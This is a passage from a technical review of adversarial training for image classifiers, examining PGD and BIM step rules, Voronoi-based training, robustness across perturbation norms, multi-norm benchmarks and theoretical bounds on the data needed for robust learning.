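- A raw step multiplies the gradient by the step size.
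- A length-normalised step first divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length, which keeps its direction and makes every step equally long.
- A sign step replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, as under ℓ∞, and the program then clips the total change to an ℓ2 length of ε.

Suppose the gradient is 0.001 along the line and 0.01 across it, and is the same everywhere. The table shows the results of taking 30 steps of size 0.05 from the original point with a budget of 1.

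| Step rule | One step (along, across) | After 30 steps (along, across) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.00005, 0.0005 | 0.0015, 0.015 |
| Length-normalised | 0.005, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.995 |
| Sign, clipped to length 1 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.71, 0.71 |

The raw step barely moves. This also happens on images, because most entries of the raw gradient on MNIST are between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, too small to change a pixel noticeably. The length-normalised step goes almost straight across. The sign step moves diagonally, even though the gradient across the line is ten times the gradient along it. It would do the same if the sideways gradient were a million times smaller, because taking the sign discards the size of each nonzero entry. The diagonal path uses up the budget at 0.71 across, well short of the midline.

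The reported PGD examples resemble this last case, with the perturbation split between the two directions and the end point too close to the data. If PGD took sign steps and BIM took length-normalised steps, the difference between their results would appear even on a network with perfectly informative gradients.

### What the CleverHans code did

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell took their attacks from CleverHans, a public library of attack programs, and cite version 2.1.0. In that version, PGD steps along the sign of the gradient whichever norm the user chooses, and uses the norm only afterwards, to clip the change to the budget. BIM instead calls the library's FGSM routine at every step with the chosen norm. Under ℓ2, that routine divides the gradient by its length. The same rule appears in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils*, a later copy of the library's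 helper code.

This combination would produce the reported pictures. It also contradicts the appendix's explanation that FGSM and BIM beat PGD because they ignore the size of the gradient, since the sign rule in this PGD program ignores size too. The program differs from the BIM program in that it distorts the direction.

The code doesn't settle the matter, because citing a version does not prove that the experiment used it. The experiments were written in PyTorch, while the cited version of the library worked only with TensorFlow, so someone must have converted or rewritten the code. In a later CleverHans release, BIM and PGD are the same program and both take length-normalised steps under ℓ2, so they would differ only in the random start. The sign-step explanation is therefore a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. If it is right, the PGD perturbations in the picture should lean at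 close to 45 degrees, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give no angles.

The random start could cause some sideways drift by itself. If the gradient points exactly across and PGD starts 0.6 to the side of the original point, PGD needs 16 length-normalised steps to reach the edge of the budget, at 0.6 along and 0.8 across. In the remaining 14 steps it slides along the edge towards the midline and stops at about 0.33 along and 0.95 across. BIM starts at the original point and moves straight to the edge at the midline. The effect is smaller than with sign steps, but in the same direction as the reported difference.

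Practitioners have disagreed about which rule is right. In *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation*, a GitHub thread about CleverHans, one user points out that the Madry group's software normalises the gradient before each step. Another replies that this departs from the strict definition of projected gradient descent. A paper that reports "ℓ2 PGD" without stating the rule omits a detail that can determine the result.

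### If the training attack was weak

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the library's PGD attack both to train and to test their networks. If that attack took sign steps, the networks really would be less robust to BIM than to PGD, but because of an incomplete search during training, not misleading gradients. In two dimensions, the training examples would mostly end about 0.7 of the way from their own line to the midline. Any boundary in the gap between the two classes' examples would fit them, so BIM could succeed at budgets below 1.

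The problem would get worse in higher dimensions. In codimension 500 the input has 502 coordinates, and a sign step of 0.05 in each of them has a length of about 1.12, which exceeds the budget. Clipping then leaves a change of only 1/√502 ≈ 0.045 in every coordinate, including the only one that leads to the other plane. In codimension 10 the change is 0.29. As codimension grows, the network would train on examples that move less and less towards the other class, and BIM would succeed at smaller and smaller budgets, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell observed.

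These figures assume that the gradient keeps the same sign in every coordinate. If some signs flip between steps, the movement in those coordinates partly cancels and more of the budget goes across. Higher codimension also made the ordinarily trained networks less robust on CIRCLES, where there was no training attack. It may well do the same to PGD-trained networks, for the geometric reasons in the paper. But the decline on PLANES cannot confirm the theory until someone rules out that it happened because the training attack weakened as the dimension grew.

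### From the toy network to the released ones

Mądry and colleagues trained their released networks under ℓ∞, where BIM and PGD take the same sign steps, so neither the appendix's explanation nor the sign-step hypothesis can explain a difference between the two attacks. In tests on the released networks, FGSM was weaker than the iterative attacks, the reverse of the claim. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found this on the released MNIST network at a budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 39% under FGSM and 0% under BIM.

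The random start could still weaken PGD under ℓ∞. PGD starts a short distance from the data, so gradients that are informative on the data but misleading nearby would hurt it more than BIM. This might explain the one measured exception, the Fashion-MNIST network that was less accurate under BIM than under PGD. Nobody seems to have checked whether its gradients behave this way.

### The 2019 follow-up

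The appendix seems to have drawn no detailed published reply, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their follow-up. That paper doesn't repeat the claim about obfuscated gradients or compare PGD with the other attacks, and it describes the PGD attack used in Madry training as a strong adversary. It develops the geometric part of the argument instead, though leaving out the appendix is not a retraction, especially in a much shorter paper.

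They proposed to change the region in which the training attack may search. Madry training searches a ball of radius ε around each training point. The new method searches the point's Voronoi cell, the set of all inputs closer to that point than to any other training point:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in Vor(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Cells of different classes never overlap, so the method needs no value for ε. A cell is larger where other classes are farther away. In practice, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ignore training points of the same class, since the attack can harmlessly move among them, and check only the 10 nearest points in each other class. The attack starts at the training point, follows the gradient, and stops when the next step would leave the permitted region.

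On the planes, this removes the gap above the test points. No ball of radius 1 around a training point reaches the space directly above a test point, but if the grids line up, the permitted region of a neighbouring training point covers that space up to the midline.

The score used to compare the methods is the lower of the accuracies under FGSM and BIM at each budget, averaged over all budgets up to the largest tested. A score of 1 would mean no mistakes at any budget.

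| Dataset | Madry training | Voronoi training |
|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On PLANES, Madry training's robustness score fell by only 0.07 as codimension rose, and the network's accuracy under attack still averaged 87% in codimension 500. Voronoi training scored higher at both codimensions but fell by the same amount, so it improved robustness without slowing the decline. If the Madry-style baseline still used sign steps, part of Voronoi training's lead may come from a better attack rather than the shape of the region.

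On MNIST, the two networks were almost equally accurate up to a budget of 0.3, the limit for which the Madry network was trained. At 0.4, the Voronoi network was 76.3% accurate and the Madry network 2.6%. However, a Madry network trained with a budget of 0.4 and for longer (150 epochs) scored 0.76 on the averaged measure, so about two thirds of the improvement came from training on larger changes. That network was less accurate than the other two at budgets below 0.3, and its accuracy still dropped sharply beyond 0.4.

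The MNIST figures are also probably too high, because the evaluation used only FGSM and BIM, and gradient attacks can miss adversarial examples on robust MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, the method brought no overall gain, since it made the network more robust to larger changes but less accurate on clean images.

The follow-up gives the geometric argument some support, at least on simple data, but the claim about PGD still rests on the 2018 pictures. A small experiment could test that claim. One would train the two-dimensional network twice, once with sign steps and once with length-normalised steps. One would then attack both networks with each rule, from the original points and from random ones, and report accuracy at several budgets below 1. If PGD with length-normalised steps still did clearly worse than BIM from the same starting points, the sign-step hypothesis would be wrong. With a few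 hundred training points and 100 hidden units, the test would run on a laptop.

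## Attacks larger or different in kind from those used in training

Adversarial training with one size limit in one norm does not directly train a network to resist larger changes to the input or changes of another kind. Real attackers don't have to respect the defender's limit, so it matters how much robustness carries over to such changes.

### Beyond the trained budget

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked the released MNIST network with budgets above the 0.3 used in its training. At ε = 0.5, the network classified 39% of images correctly under FGSM and none under BIM. A nearest neighbour classifier scored 78% on the same altered images in both tests. The two classifiers did about equally well at budgets up to 0.3.

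The network's thresholding filters probably explain the sudden drop. In the copy that Tramèr and Boneh inspected, a budget of 0.3 leaves every filter's output at zero on black pixels. But a budget of 0.5 can raise the steepest filter's output to about 1.34 × 0.2 ≈ 0.27 at hundreds of pixels at once, which the later layers were not trained to handle.

The comparison with the nearest neighbour classifier needs caution for two reasons. First, the attacks followed the network's gradients, so they were white-box attacks on the network but only transfer attacks on the nearest neighbour classifier. Second, an attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed for the nearest neighbour classifier fooled it but not the network. This attack repeatedly finds the training images closest to the input, then moves the input away from those in the correct class and towards those in other classes.

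They suggest combining the two classifiers, since their errors differ. But Tramèr and Boneh warn that combining classifiers that are each robust to one kind of change may produce one that is robust to neither. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also regard the network's resistance to the nearest neighbour attack as partly a fault, because some of the altered digits had started to look like other digits. Most people would read one altered digit as an 8, but the network still called it a 0 with 91% confidence.

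No classifier can be robust at ε = 0.5, because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. True robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of the most common digit, which in the MNIST test set is the 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images (11.35%). The nearest neighbour classifier's 78% is far above what it would score under an attack aimed at it, and the network's 0% is only about 11 points below the best possible result.

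Budgets between 0.3 and 0.5 are a fairer test. In the 2019 follow-up on Voronoi training, the Madry network's accuracy at 0.4 was 2.6%, so its robustness does end soon after the trained limit.

Chen and colleagues tested the Madry MNIST network with perturbation limits of 0.3 and 0.6. Accuracy fell from 93% at the smaller limit to 15% at the larger one under an untargeted ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, run on 100 images. But it fell only from 96.8% to 94.6% under DeepFool, and stayed at 100% under FGSM, which is hard to reconcile with the 39% accuracy under FGSM at a limit of 0.5. Their FGSM probably took steps far shorter than the limit allowed. They also applied the limit only after each attack had finished, and counted the attack as failed if the change was larger. An attack that isn't designed to stay within the limit can fail this test even when a permitted adversarial example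 exists, so their high accuracy figures are weak evidence of robustness.

### Retraining with a larger budget

The obvious remedy is to train with a larger ε. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, tried this on MNIST with ten values of ε from 0.1 to 1.0. They used 40 PGD steps of size ε/20 and attacked each network with the same ε as in training.

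| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 0.7 | 10.28% | 10.28% |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

Sharma and Chen conclude that PGD training can't succeed above 0.3. The failed networks' accuracies exactly match the shares of ones (11.35%) and sevens (10.28%) in the test set, so each network was almost certainly giving the same answer for every image.

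At perturbation sizes of 0.5 and above, no classifier can do better against a perfect attacker than always answering "1". At 0.4 a classifier can do better, because a threshold of 0.5 still separates black pixels from white ones. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell later trained a Madry network at 0.4 for 150 epochs, and it worked reasonably well.

The failure at 0.4 was therefore probably an optimisation problem. A network that ignores the image and gives each digit a probability of about 10% has a cross-entropy of about 2.3. Early in training, a network that uses the image may have a higher loss than this under such a strong attack, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to ignore the image. Once the output no longer depends on the image, the gradients do little to help the network recover.

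### Large changes to a few pixels

The rules of the MNIST competition limited every pixel's change to 0.3. Sharma and Chen thought this unrealistic, because an attacker might prefer to change a few pixels a lot. They used the elastic-net attack, EAD, which searches for an image x′ that minimises

c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

The function f falls as a wrong class gains a lead over the other classes, and stops falling once the lead reaches a chosen confidence, κ. The constant c weights f against the size of the change. With β = 0, EAD is the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack. The squared term barely penalizes a tiny change to a pixel, while the ℓ1 term penalizes it in proportion to its size, so a positive β makes the attack drop tiny changes that achieve little.

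In these transfer attacks, Sharma and Chen built each example against three ordinarily trained networks at once and then tested it on the released Madry network, using 1,000 test images. They compared EAD with PGD and with BIM, which they call I-FGM. For PGD and BIM, they chose the smallest ε that gave the highest success rate. In the table, an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, and a targeted attack only if it produces one chosen in advance. The sizes are averages over successful examples.

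| Attack | Untargeted success | ℓ1 size | ℓ∞ size | Targeted success | ℓ1 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 0.80 | 68.5% | 188.3 | 0.60 |
| BIM | 99.8% | 199.4 | 0.90 | 75.1% | 144.5 | 0.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 0.94 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 0.99 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 0.97 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 1.00 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 1.00 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 1.00 |

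At κ = 50, untargeted EAD matched PGD's success rate with about a fifth of the total change. All the attacks far exceeded the ℓ∞ limit used in training, so none of these results contradicts Mądry and colleagues' claims about the network.

In the targeted test, BIM had a higher success rate than PGD and a smaller total change. Neither attack used the Madry network's gradients, so misleading gradients there can't explain the difference, and the result doesn't show that Madry models overfit to PGD. PGD's random start is a likelier cause, since it adds noise to every pixel and later steps may not remove it. The two attacks also differed in budget and step size.

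Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's changes are barely visible, while PGD leaves obvious noise even at ε = 0.3. Their evidence is sample images rather than a test on human viewers, and the samples use κ = 10, at which untargeted EAD succeeded only 39.9% of the time. At κ = 50, the average ℓ1 size was 57.7, which is hardly minimal when the pixel values of an average MNIST digit add up to only about 100. They are still right that ℓ∞ size alone is a poor measure of visibility.

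Attacks with an ℓ0 limit can change only a small number of pixels, but by any amount. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that Schott and colleagues used such an attack to reduce the released network's accuracy to 0%.

### How robustness carries over between kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on one kind of attack each (ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2) and tested them on all three to measure how much robustness carries over between kinds. The budgets were 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2.

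| Trained on | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ1 | Under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

Robustness largely carried over between ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but robustness to either gave no protection against ℓ∞ attacks, and robustness to ℓ∞ attacks gave none against ℓ1 or ℓ2. This is partly due to the sizes of the budgets. Changing every pixel by 0.3 produces an ℓ2 change of 8.4, more than four times the budget used to train the ℓ2 network. An ℓ2 budget of 2 lets an attacker turn four black pixels white, a change that ℓ∞ training never covers.

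On CIFAR-10, training against ℓ1 attacks gave more protection against ℓ∞ attacks than the reverse. The budgets were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 for ℓ1 (about 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). The ℓ1-trained network scored 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks, while the ℓ∞-trained network scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh also cite ImageNet experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which networks trained on one kind of change were not robust to others.

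Some changes look small to a human viewer but are large in every norm. For example, moving a one-pixel-wide white line sideways by one pixel on a black background changes each affected pixel by the full range. Tramèr and Boneh tested shifts of up to 3 pixels combined with rotations of up to 30 degrees, trying the small combinations one by one. The ℓ∞-trained network kept 0.2% accuracy on MNIST and 8.9% on CIFAR-10, where an undefended network kept 5.9%. Training on rotations and shifts raised the ℓ∞-trained network's figures to 94.6% and 82.5%, but left accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at zero on both datasets.

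### Is this overfitting?

Schott and colleagues wrote that Madry's defence "overfits" on the ℓ∞ metric. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree and say the network "performed exactly as intended". In their view, the decision boundary that is safest under ℓ∞ generally differs from the one safest under ℓ2, so a network that learns the first should do worse under the second. They prove this for a simple arrangement of data.

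They also point out that Schott and colleagues' models have the same problem. One, ABS, compares how well a separate generative model of each digit can reproduce the image. Its accuracy was 80% under ℓ2 attacks but 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. A version that first rounds the pixels to black or white scored 77% under ℓ∞ attacks and 39% under ℓ2 attacks.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell have the better case about the word "overfitting". It normally means doing well on the training data and badly on new data of the same kind, but the released network resists ℓ∞ attacks on new images. (They separately claim that Madry models overfit to PGD, which concerns how the attack searches within the ℓ∞ budget.) However, a conflict between norms may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. When Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on all three norms together, accuracy under ℓ2 rose from 11.3% to between 56% and 58%,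 while accuracy under ℓ∞ fell by only 14 to 19 points. It is still unclear whether a network could gain this accuracy under ℓ2 without losing any under ℓ∞.

Whether such a network is adequate in deployment depends on what the ℓ∞ limit was for. The network is adequate if the attacker really can change each pixel only slightly, but if the limit was a stand-in for "any change that people wouldn't notice", the limit covers only a small part of what the network needs to resist.

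### Training against several kinds of change at once

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several kinds of attack with two strategies, both of which run every attack on each training image. The "max" strategy then trains on the adversarial image with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

Training against ℓ1 perturbations also required a faster attack. The standard ℓ1 version of PGD changes only the pixel with the largest gradient at each step, which is far too slow for training. The replacement changes a chosen fraction of the pixels at each step, picking those with the largest gradients and skipping any pixel already at the end of its range.

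The table gives accuracy when the attacker may choose the most harmful kind of change for each image. The third column compares specialised networks, each tested on the kind of attack it was trained against, and gives the lowest accuracy among them. This is the best one could hope for if training on one kind didn't interfere with the others. In the last column, the attacker may also mix two kinds of change in one image.

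| Data and kinds of change | Best network trained on one kind | Ideal without interference | "Max" training | "Max" training, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 6.8% | 71.8% | 52.4% | – |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 0.2% | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 53.1% | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 8.7% | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

Training on several kinds of attack helped in every case, but fell 5 to 8 points short of the ideal in three cases and 19 points short in the fourth, where gradient masking widened the gap. The loss of accuracy on clean images was small. With ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 91.2%, close to the 92.0% and 90.8% of networks trained on only one kind, though an undefended network reached 95.7%. The computation for the attacks grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

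Part of the shortfall comes from the training method rather than from incompatible goals. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black areas at the edges, so a simple rule could send images with black edges to the rotation-trained network and all others to the ℓ∞-trained one. On the reported figures, this rule would average (82.5 + 71.0) / 2 ≈ 76.8% across the two attacks, while the best jointly trained network averaged 73.0%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that failing to learn such an easy rule may reflect a limitation of adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they may have relied more on memorising images.

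A mixed attack splits its budget between two kinds of change. Mixing two norms doesn't help against a linear classifier. If the full ℓ∞ budget raises the loss by 4 and the full ℓ1 budget raises it by 6, half of each raises it by 5, so the attacker does better with ℓ1 alone. The small drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 61.1% to 58.0%, is consistent with this. Combining a small rotation with a little noise was much more harmful, and lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by another 21 points. A network trained against each kind of change can therefore still be vulnerable to combinations of them.

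### Benchmarks with many kinds of attack

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks under nine kinds of attack. Besides the three norms, these included colour shifts, small pixel displacements, elastic distortions, changes made through JPEG compression, and changes limited by a learned measure of how different two images look. Each attack was run at 20 strengths, for 180 tests per network. Every network faced some kinds of attack that it hadn't been trained on.

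Because some attacks are harder to resist than others, Dai and colleagues scored each network's accuracy on an attack relative to that of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack. A network with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the ResNet-18 has 60%. The highest average score was 67.76, for a network trained on all three norms with extra data. A network trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million additional synthetic images, came second with 65.44.

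Dai and colleagues found that each of the 16 networks did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. The highest of these worst-case scores, each taken over 180 tests, was 3.30. Elastic distortions and pixel displacements were the most damaging attacks. The best scores against them, averaged over all strengths, were only 38.48 and 50.35. In separate experiments with networks trained on the learned measure, extra data raised the average score but not the worst-case score. Longer training lowered the worst-case score because it reduced robustness to elastic distortions.

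Progress on the three norms alone has been slow since 2019. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) compare methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, counting an image as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under AutoAttack in all three norms. Their method penalises correlations between a network's weights. They added it to *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), which makes the network's outputs more similar under attacks in different norms. The comparison uses a smaller set of attack budgets, with 2/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, and a larger set, with 8/255 and 1.5. The ℓ1 budget is 12 in both.

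| Method | Clean, smaller budgets | All three norms | Clean, larger budgets | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | 85.6% | 56.4% | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| *RAMP* | 86.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% | 37.1% |
| *RAMP* with S2O | 87.1% | 59.9% | 74.9% | 37.5% |

Seven years of work thus added 3.5 points at the smaller budgets and 1.9 at the larger ones. Clean accuracy dropped more than in the 2019 experiments. In the same paper, a ResNet-18 with ordinary ℓ∞ training reached 82.4% on clean images and 47.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best multi-norm network reached 74.9% and 43.4%, so protecting against the other two norms lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on clean images and 3.7 points under the ℓ∞ attack.

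At the larger budgets, the best network's accuracy under all three norms was only 0.1 points below its accuracy under ℓ2 alone. Nearly every image that survived the ℓ2 attack also survived the other two, so any further gain has to come mainly from improving ℓ2 robustness. Tramèr and Boneh had similarly found that most images were robust either to every kind of change or to none.

Results from different papers can be hard to compare because the papers define the combined score differently. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A network with 60% accuracy under one and 40% under the other would score 50% by that definition, but at most 40% if it had to classify each image correctly under both attacks.

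Another approach to unforeseen attacks is to update the network when a new one appears. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) develops this idea. According to Talluri's review, the paper tests more than 100 combinations of attacks and uses a penalty on the network's output scores to help preserve robustness to earlier attacks. Talluri notes that this does not guarantee robustness to kinds of attack not used in training.

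## What theorems say about training near the data points

Attacks and benchmarks test particular networks, while a theorem can cover every network and every attack at once. But a theorem applies only to data that meet its assumptions, and the data in the theorems below are much simpler than photographs. Many of these theorems start from the fact that adversarial training uses only inputs within a distance ε of the training examples, while an attacker starts from an input the network has never seen.

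### How much space the training balls cover

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the volumes of two regions. The training balls contain every point within ε of a training example. The tube contains every point within ε of the data surface, so a robust classifier has to be right everywhere in it. Let k be the dimension of the surface, V its k-dimensional volume (its area if k = 2), d the number of input dimensions and n the number of training points. Under ℓ2, they prove that

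volume of balls / volume of tube ≤ π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · nε^k / V

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole numbers m. The proof overestimates the volume of the balls by ignoring overlap between them. It underestimates the volume of the tube by placing a (d−k)-dimensional ball of radius ε perpendicular to the surface at each point and adding up the volumes. This works if ε is small enough that the perpendicular balls don't overlap.

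The two planes from the synthetic experiment each have an area of 400, so V = 800, with n = 450 and ε = 1. For k = 2 the ratio of the gamma functions is 2/d, and the bound becomes (2π/d) × (450/800) ≈ 3.5/d. In three dimensions the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. In 100 dimensions the balls cover at most 3.5% of the tube, and in 500 dimensions at most 0.7%. Raising the bound to 100% in 500 dimensions would take about 64,000 training points.

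However, nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional tube is near its outer edge. In 500 dimensions, only about 10⁻²³ of it lies within 0.9 of the planes. A point at distance h from a plane is inside a ball if the point directly beneath it on the plane is within √(1 − h²) of a training point, whatever the number of dimensions. With the experiment's grid spacing of √2, the balls cover the whole plane at h = 0, about 57% of positions at h = 0.8, 30% at 0.9 and 3% at 0.99. The covered share of the volume falls as dimensions are added because more of the volume is near the edge, where coverage is poor. An attacker also doesn't pick points from the tube at random and needs only one uncovered point that the network misclassifies. Uncovered points already exist in three dimensions.

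### The gap between balls and nearest neighbours

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compare ball-based training with a nearest neighbour classifier. Let r be the distance from the data to the ideal boundary, and suppose every point on the surface is within δ of a training point of its own class. An attacked input is at most ε from its own surface, so it is at most ε + δ from a training point of the right class and at least 2r − ε from any point of another class. The nearest neighbour classifier is therefore right whenever δ ≤ 2(r − ε). Training on balls of radius r guarantees the right answer only if the attacked input falls inside one of them, which requires δ ≤ r − ε, so the training points must be twice as close together.

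On the flat planes, where r = 1, Pythagoras's theorem gives exact limits of 2√(1 − ε) for nearest neighbours and √(1 − ε²) for balls. At ε = 0.5 these are 1.41 and 0.87. The number of points needed to cover a k-dimensional surface grows as 1/δ^k, so ball-based training needs 2^k / (1 + ε)^(k/2) times as many points as nearest neighbours do, which is always at least 2^(k/2). The factor is only 2.7 for the planes at ε = 0.5, but at least 1,000 for a 20-dimensional surface. In their 2019 follow-up, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say only that the gap is of the order of 2^(k/2). This is safer, because the standard formulas for the number of covering points are accurate only up to a constant factor.

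The number of training points that nearest neighbour classifiers need also grows exponentially with k. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove a guarantee that doesn't assume a low-dimensional surface. If some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size m, then 37 × ⌈1/m⌉^d training points give a nearest neighbour classifier at least 99% robust accuracy, on average, against changes of half that size. For MNIST, where d is 784 pixels, that number has 238 digits when m = 0.5.

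### What networks do outside the balls

The coverage argument and the comparison with nearest neighbours both assume that the learner may do anything outside the balls around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell write that adversarial examples will remain if the method "behaves arbitrarily" there. Trained networks don't behave arbitrarily outside the balls, even when the training method guarantees nothing there. Two different photographs almost always differ by more than 8/255 at some pixel, so nearly every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside all the training balls. A network that classified those images arbitrarily would have an accuracy of about 10%. The released Madry network has an accuracy of 87% on test images, and 44% under AutoAttack.

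Robustness carries over to new images less well than ordinary accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. It classified almost all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. On MNIST the two figures were close. So the balls around the training points are a poor guide to how well a network classifies new photographs under attack. It does far better on them than the worst case in the theorem, and far worse than on its training set.

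*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) offers one explanation, again for a simplified model. It proves that adversarial training generalises if every training example contains a feature that the network can learn. If a few examples lack one, the network memorises the noise in those examples, which eventually makes it less robust on new data.

Another geometric account is based on the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), if this set fills 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, almost any image is close to it. In a toy model with random ellipsoids, the squared ℓ2 distance from an image to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid fills more dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every pixel by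 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of only 1.7. The toy model therefore supports the claim that classes filling more dimensions are closer to images, but it can't explain why such small changes succeed.

### More data for robust learning

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can require more data than standard learning, whatever the training method. In their Gaussian model, each input is the centre of its class plus random noise. The centres are θ for one class and −θ for the other, where θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise has a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times d^(1/4).

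One labelled example is enough to build an accurate linear classifier, whose weights are the example multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. For example, if d is 1,000,000, the entries of θ are all 1 or −1, and σ is 10, each weight is mostly noise, but the noise averages out over a million inputs. The score on a new positive example averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 100,000, so it almost always has the right sign.

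Under attack, the noise no longer averages out. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.25 shifts each input coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 8 million, so the score drops by 2 million and changes sign. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 10 to 2 and the drop in score to about 450,000, which is too little to change the sign. In general, the number of examples has to grow with ε²σ², which is on the order of ε²√d at the largest permitted σ.

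The lower bound nearly matches the upper bound. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, barely better than always giving the same answer. A learner with few examples has only a weak estimate of each entry of θ. An attacker whose budget is larger than every one of these estimates can cancel them all, so the learner can't tell attacked examples of the two classes apart. The logarithm appears because the budget has to exceed the largest of d estimates rather than a typical one.

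This result is about how much data is needed, since the model does have a robust classifier, which uses θ as its weights. The result is also an average over many possible values of θ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be less noisy than the model, or that an algorithm may work for the kinds of θ that occur in practice while failing for most others. Convolutional layers already build some knowledge of what occurs in practice into a network. I would therefore not multiply the size of CIFAR-10 by √3,072 ≈ 55 and treat the result as the amount of data needed for a robust classifier.

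The form of the data matters as much as their dimension. In a variant inspired by MNIST, every pixel is +1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed class pattern slightly more often than chance. Here, too, one example is enough to train an accurate classifier, while robust *linear* classifiers need far more. But rounding every pixel to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this first can learn robustly from one example. The Madry network learned the same kind of thresholding on MNIST. When Schmidt and colleagues built a thresholding layer into an MNIST network, ordinary training gave it nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. The layer made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

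The extra examples don't need labels. A rough classifier built from one labelled example is right on nearly all clean inputs, so it can label the others, and averaging the newly labelled examples gives robust weights. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice in the Gaussian model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that the number of unlabelled examples needed matches the labelled case up to a constant factor, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) obtains high robust accuracy where that is impossible with the labelled data alone. *Robust Alignment* (2026) closes the gap using a different estimator and on the order of √d unlabelled points.

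### From a square root to an exponential gap, and to none

Prach and Lampert constructed a case in which robustness is much harder to learn. Each input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. One last coordinate also contains the label, but at a tiny scale. An ordinary classifier uses only this coordinate and is always right. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it has to apply the rule, because an attacker can set the last coordinate to zero. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 dimensions, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a learned classifier can do no better than chance, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average over the possible rules.

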